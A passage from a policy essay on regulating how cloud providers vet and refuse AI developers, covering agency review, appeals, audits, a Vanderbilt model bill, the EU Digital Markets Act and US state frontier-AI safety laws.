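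A legislature could instead make providers report large orders and leave the decision to an agency. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead if the authorities have done nothing. A cloud firm could likewise report the start-up's order and fill it after 30 days unless the agency objected. A competent official would ask for the fund's registration papers, see that the tool had identified the wrong company and let the order through. Keeping 4,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste about $6.8 million of rent at March 2026 prices. But customers usually book orders of this size well ahead, so much of the 30 days could pass while they were already waiting for delivery.

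If the agency refused, it would have to give reasons that a court could review, as long as the legislature chose an agency fully subject to ordinary administrative law, which BIS is not. An agency can also act out of political hostility, as a judge found in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

The comparison changes if the cloud firm has identified its customer correctly but thinks the customer's model is dangerous. Suppose the start-up is training a model to design proteins, and the firm's staff fear it could also design toxins. Because the threshold and the list don't cover toxins, the provider would have to serve the start-up unless the legislature added a criterion so broad that it restored the provider's discretion. An agency could ask the start-up for test results and, if it employed biologists, consult them. If providers reported 200 orders a year and each took an official three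 weeks, the agency would need about 13 reviewers. The office would be small, but its staff would need to understand AI training well enough to argue with developers.

| | Provider decides | Provider applies a published rule | Provider reports, agency decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives reasons | Nobody has to | Provider cites the rule; agency explains a listing | Agency |
| Who hears the appeal | The provider, if it wants to | Agency, then a court | A tribunal or court |
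| Delay from the mistaken match | An afternoon, or no correction at all | A few days | Up to 30 days |
| Public expertise needed | Very little | Enough to set a threshold and keep a list | Enough to judge a training plan |

Emergencies need a separate rule, because a cloud firm that sees a customer attacking a hospital's computers should not wait 30 days for permission to stop it. American courts can issue an urgent order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. A similar rule could let a provider suspend a customer at once if it told the agency the same day. The provider would then have to restore service after 14 days unless the agency had confirmed the suspension.

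A published rule also does not stop a provider from refusing more people than the rule requires. A week after BIS's threshold took effect, sellers reportedly banned neoclouds from serving any Chinese customers. Limiting such refusals requires further safeguards.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

A law could make providers publish their grounds for refusing customers. The start-up would then know before applying that a provider turned away companies with, say, a 25% Chinese shareholder. A smuggler would also know this and could arrange for the shareholder to own 24%. Published criteria help honest customers more when they concern facts that are hard to fake, such as the number of chips a customer wants.

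Refusal statistics would help outsiders check for favouritism, but providers have few large customers. If a provider refused 20% of its partner lab's rivals and 10% of everyone else, a researcher would need about 200 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A provider with a few dozen very large customers could favour its partner for years before researchers could show it statistically. Statistics are more promising for medium-sized orders, or if providers publish them in a common format that lets researchers pool them. Waiting times may be more informative than refusal rates, because every application has a waiting time.

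American lending law could be a model for requiring providers to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and a consumer it turns down is entitled to specific reasons. Under the Act's regulations, citing "internal standards or policies" is not specific enough. Larger businesses get written reasons only if they ask. Lenders do this for millions of people, so a cloud firm could do it for its large orders. A law for cloud providers could also treat silence after 30 days as a refusal, so that they could not avoid giving reasons by never deciding. Some providers would give false reasons, but an auditor could check a claimed lack of capacity, for example, against booking records.

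The start-up would also need someone outside the firm to complain to, and secret evidence need not prevent this. Since 2009, people on the United Nations' Al-Qaida sanctions list have been able to petition an independent Ombudsperson, who can review confidential information if a government agrees to share it. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the removal takes effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously objects or a member takes the case to the Security Council. A similar reviewer for compute could order a cloud firm to put the start-up back in its old place in the queue. The order would not free chips the firm had already rented out, and 60 days is a long wait for a start-up, though shorter than most of the lawsuits it could bring now.

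None of these safeguards changes a provider's reasons for refusing lawful customers, but protection from liability could. US law shields banks that report a customer as suspicious, and a newer provision protects a bank that keeps an account open at the written request of law enforcement. But a firm that checks a customer properly, serves it and turns out to be wrong about it has little comparable protection.

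In the earlier illustration, a small customer is worth $2 million in profit but carries a 1% chance of a breach that would cost the seller $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so it makes sense to refuse the customer. If the law excused sellers who had carried out specified checks, and this protection covered nine breaches in ten, the expected loss would fall to $500,000 and the seller would accept the customer. But sellers would have no reason to look beyond the specified checks, so the regulator would have to update them as evaders adapted. A statute also cannot protect a company from the displeasure of officials who decide on its next export licence.

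### Walls and audits

A provider that also builds models could keep its vetting staff apart from its sales and model teams. Customers' answers would be stored where those teams could not read them, and the vetting staff's pay would not depend on sales or on a partner lab's share price. This would mainly protect a rival's secrets. It would do less to keep the decision fair, because the vetting staff would still work for a company that gained from refusing a rival.

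Amazon's record as a retailer gives some reason for caution. It had a policy against using data about individual sellers on its marketplace to develop its own competing products. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had done so anyway, and Amazon opened an investigation. Two years later it gave the European Commission binding promises not to use such data, with a trustee to monitor them. A wall between sales and compliance is also expensive for a small neocloud, where one person may do both jobs.

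An outside auditor could examine files that a refused customer cannot see. To test for bias, the auditor could remove the names from a sample of applications and ask a second reviewer to decide them again. If the provider had rejected rivals that the second reviewer accepted, it would need to explain why. Investigators of housing discrimination send matched pairs of applicants to the same landlord, but that method would be hard to use here because few people could pose convincingly as a customer with $82 million to spend. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a conflict of interest, so a regulator could choose the auditor and require the provider to pay.

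### The Vanderbilt model bill

Ramzanali's paper for Vanderbilt University goes further and includes the full text of a model bill for Congress. The bill would bar a cloud firm from discriminating among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. Those users would include the firm's own projects and developers in which it has invested. If chips were scarce, the firm could not favour those developers when filling orders. It could not use private information about customers' cloud use for decisions outside its cloud business, and it would have to publish its policies on denying service.

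The start-up could sue under the bill without proving that the cloud firm dominated a market, which is a big improvement on antitrust law. It could seek an injunction and three times its losses. If the refusal forced it to pay 20% more elsewhere, or about $16 million, it could win $49 million. The provider in the earlier model gained $17 million by refusing a rival, so that threat would deter it if the start-up had more than about a one in three chance of winning.

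Winning would still be hard. The bill does not require the provider to give reasons, and it creates no appeal body. The start-up would have to find a customer in a similar situation whom the provider had accepted, and the provider would answer that its safety or security concerns made the two cases different. The bill's definitions and neutrality section do not specify whether that distinction is valid. A published policy could also be as vague as "we do not support projects that pose unacceptable risks".

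The bill least protects the customers most likely to suffer from security screening. It bars private suits by any entity that a foreign adversary controls, and defines control to include owning 25% of the shares. The start-up's 30% shareholder is a Singaporean fund, so the start-up could sue. If the fund really were the Shenzhen company, the start-up could not sue, even if the refusal had nothing to do with China. The neutrality duty covers only cloud services, so a neocloud that Nvidia refused to supply with chips would have no claim under it.

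Small developers would also lose the free credits that cloud firms give new customers, which many start-ups use when they begin. The bill bans these credits and volume discounts, and Ramzanali considers both to be ways of locking customers in.

The bill would also bar companies from owning both a cloud business and a business that develops or sells AI models, starting twelve months after it became law. Amazon would have to give up either AWS or its Nova models, and in practice probably AWS, because the ban also covers businesses that only use AI. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain, since some investors value such businesses more highly when they are separate, and some customers avoid a cloud whose owner competes with them.

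Separation removes a provider's interest in its own models, the strongest motive for favouritism, more reliably than any firewall. But the bill may leave a weaker motive, because a cloud firm could apparently keep a stake of less than 25% in a lab if it had no access to the lab's sensitive information and no influence over its strategy. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic carries no votes, so Amazon might be able to keep it if it also gave up any inside information.

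Ramzanali cites the Hepburn Act of 1906, which sought to keep railways out of coal mining by barring them from carrying most goods they had produced or had an interest in. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that merely owning shares in a coal company did not count as an interest, which let railways operate much as before. Congress could avoid the same loophole by banning shareholdings outright.

The bill does not cover computing that a company uses only for itself. Google could therefore keep Gemini and its chips if it stopped renting to outsiders, but developers would then have one fewer cloud to choose from. The bill does cover cloud firms of every size, so SpaceX would have to give up either its AI models or its rental business.

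The bill would order BIS to finalise, within 90 days, its 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign customers, but without the duty to report AI training. Civil society groups had argued that the reporting duty did not reflect proven risks and would be hard to administer. Congress would give providers a clear mandate to identify their foreign customers, but would not give anyone a mandate to judge those customers' models.

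### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The European Union could impose some neutrality duties sooner because it already has the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA places fairness duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers for services such as search engines and app stores. The Commission can designate a company without proving that it is dominant. In *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study published by Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Manganelli (2026) argues that this matters for cloud services because no single cloud firm is dominant enough for an ordinary EU competition case, and the law makes it very hard to prove that several are dominant together.

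To qualify under the DMA, a service normally needs at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure miss these thresholds, mainly because only end users who deal with the cloud firm directly are counted. Someone who watches films on a service that runs on AWS, for example, is the film company's customer and does not count towards the AWS total. Manganelli points out that counting business users has a perverse effect, because a cloud firm that drives independent software companies off its platform has fewer business users and so becomes less likely to qualify.

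The Commission can also designate a company after a qualitative assessment. On November 18, 2025, it opened two investigations, one of AWS and one of Azure, and a third into whether the DMA can deal effectively with cloud services (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). In June 2026, it took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure were important gateways between businesses and their customers and that it should designate them (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

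A final decision was due in November. At the start of October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials had a draft. The Commission did not announce a decision in November. On December 6, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that two unnamed sources expected the designation but that the Commission had not confirmed it. Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply (SCL, *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within the Digital Markets Act*), so the duties would not apply before about June 2027.

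### Whether the DMA would cover a refusal

Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* that designation would bring limits on self-preferencing and requirements on interoperability and data portability. The text of the DMA is narrower than this description, which limits its use to a refused developer. Its explicit ban on self-preferencing, in Article 6(5), concerns how a gatekeeper ranks products, for example in search results. Article 6(12) comes closest to what the start-up needs. It requires gatekeepers to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access and to publish them along with a way to settle disputes, but it applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks.

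Manganelli's proposal for "cloud neutrality" is based on Article 6(6), which forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between applications and services accessed through its platform. The article might help an AWS customer who wanted to replace Amazon's Nova with a competitor's model, but it would be hard to apply to a start-up that wants chips and isn't yet a customer.

The study also relies on Article 6(2), which stops a gatekeeper from using its business users' private data to compete with them. That should protect what an existing customer discloses about its plans. But an applicant that AWS has turned away may not count as a business user, so the plans it disclosed during vetting may be unprotected.

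Which developers the duties would help may depend on why the Commission considers a cloud to be a gateway. One of Manganelli's routes to designation relies on the marketplaces where cloud firms sell other companies' software and AI models, such as Amazon Bedrock. There the cloud firm does stand between sellers and buyers, and also competes with the sellers. Duties based on that role would help a developer selling a finished model more than one that needs 4,000 chips to train a model.

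So a designated AWS could probably still refuse the start-up on safety or security grounds, or for no stated reason, without breaking the DMA. If a duty did apply, Amazon could ask the Commission for an exemption under Article 10 on grounds of public health or public security. Amazon would have to justify its security concern to a public body, which it does not have to do now.

The third investigation could matter more to refused developers than the two designations. The DMA lets the Commission extend a duty from one type of service to another without new legislation. Extending Article 6(12) to cloud services would give the start-up published conditions, protection from discrimination and somewhere to take a dispute. But the Commission has not proposed to designate Google Cloud, whose owner has a strong interest in its own Gemini models. Microsoft objected to that omission, according to InternetUA's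 *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon* (2026). The DMA also does not cover chip sales, so Nvidia could still choose which neoclouds to supply.

Critics think such rules are a mistake. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, has long objected that the DMA bans practices without requiring regulators to show that the practices harm consumers or letting companies prove that they are efficient. AWS says the new rules threaten investment and innovation in Europe. These fears look exaggerated, at least for refusals to serve customers, because the existing duties would hardly restrict a provider's choice of customers.

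Manganelli, who supports regulating cloud firms, raises a more serious difficulty. The DMA assumes a platform that connects two groups of users, whereas a cloud firm mostly sells an input to other businesses, like a telephone network leasing its lines. If the Commission relied only on the firms' size and how hard it is for customers to leave, it would confuse market power with being a gateway, and Amazon and Microsoft would have a good argument in court.

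### Regulating developers directly

California, New York and Illinois put safety duties on the developers themselves. California's SB 53, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and a register of large developers. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

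These laws cover developers that cloud firms' checks would miss. Google and Meta, which mostly train on chips they own, have the same duties as developers that rent computing power. A developer accused of breaking the law also deals with a public authority, which must prove its case in court before it can collect a fine.

The laws don't cover the start-up with 4,000 chips, both because its order comes to half of 10²⁶ operations and because it has little revenue. That may be deliberate, because legislators wanted to spare small firms. It is harder to defend the treatment of a lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. In California such a lab would have to report incidents and publish some information about models it released, but it would not need a safety framework or face the law's fines, which apply only to large developers. State laws are also hard to enforce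 against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the country.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. If the start-up used all its chips to train one model, it would reach the threshold in about two and a half months, and it would have to notify the Commission if it offered the model in the EU.

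All these laws depend on developers coming forward. This is hardly a problem for the largest, because a company with $500 million in revenue and a nine-figure compute bill cannot easily hide. New York can identify Anthropic without a report from Amazon. But a lab that trains a very large model and never releases it might publish nothing, and California would have no obvious way to find out about it. A cloud firm could fill that gap by sending the state one notice a year, listing customers who had used enough compute to reach 10²⁶ operations. The firm would not have to judge anybody's safety or refuse any customer. The state would still need sales records from chip sellers to find developers who own their hardware.

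None of the three state laws makes a developer get permission before it trains a model. A legislature that wanted to require permission could license developers and have an agency examine them. Cloud firms would only have to check that a large customer had a licence, much as a pharmacist checks a prescription. If a developer ignored a refusal, the agency could get a court order requiring the cloud firm to cut it off. The cloud firm would still switch off the machines, but the developer would know who had ordered it and could ask the court to reverse the order.

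A government could also rent out its own compute. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers and others. A state-run cluster would be a state actor, so a customer it cut off could invoke constitutional protections that do not apply against a private cloud. Cost is a serious obstacle. Serving ten start-ups with 4,000 H100s each would cost about $820 million a year at March 2026 rents, and under the law the project depends on funding from the legislature. The state would probably also have to buy many of the chips from Nvidia.
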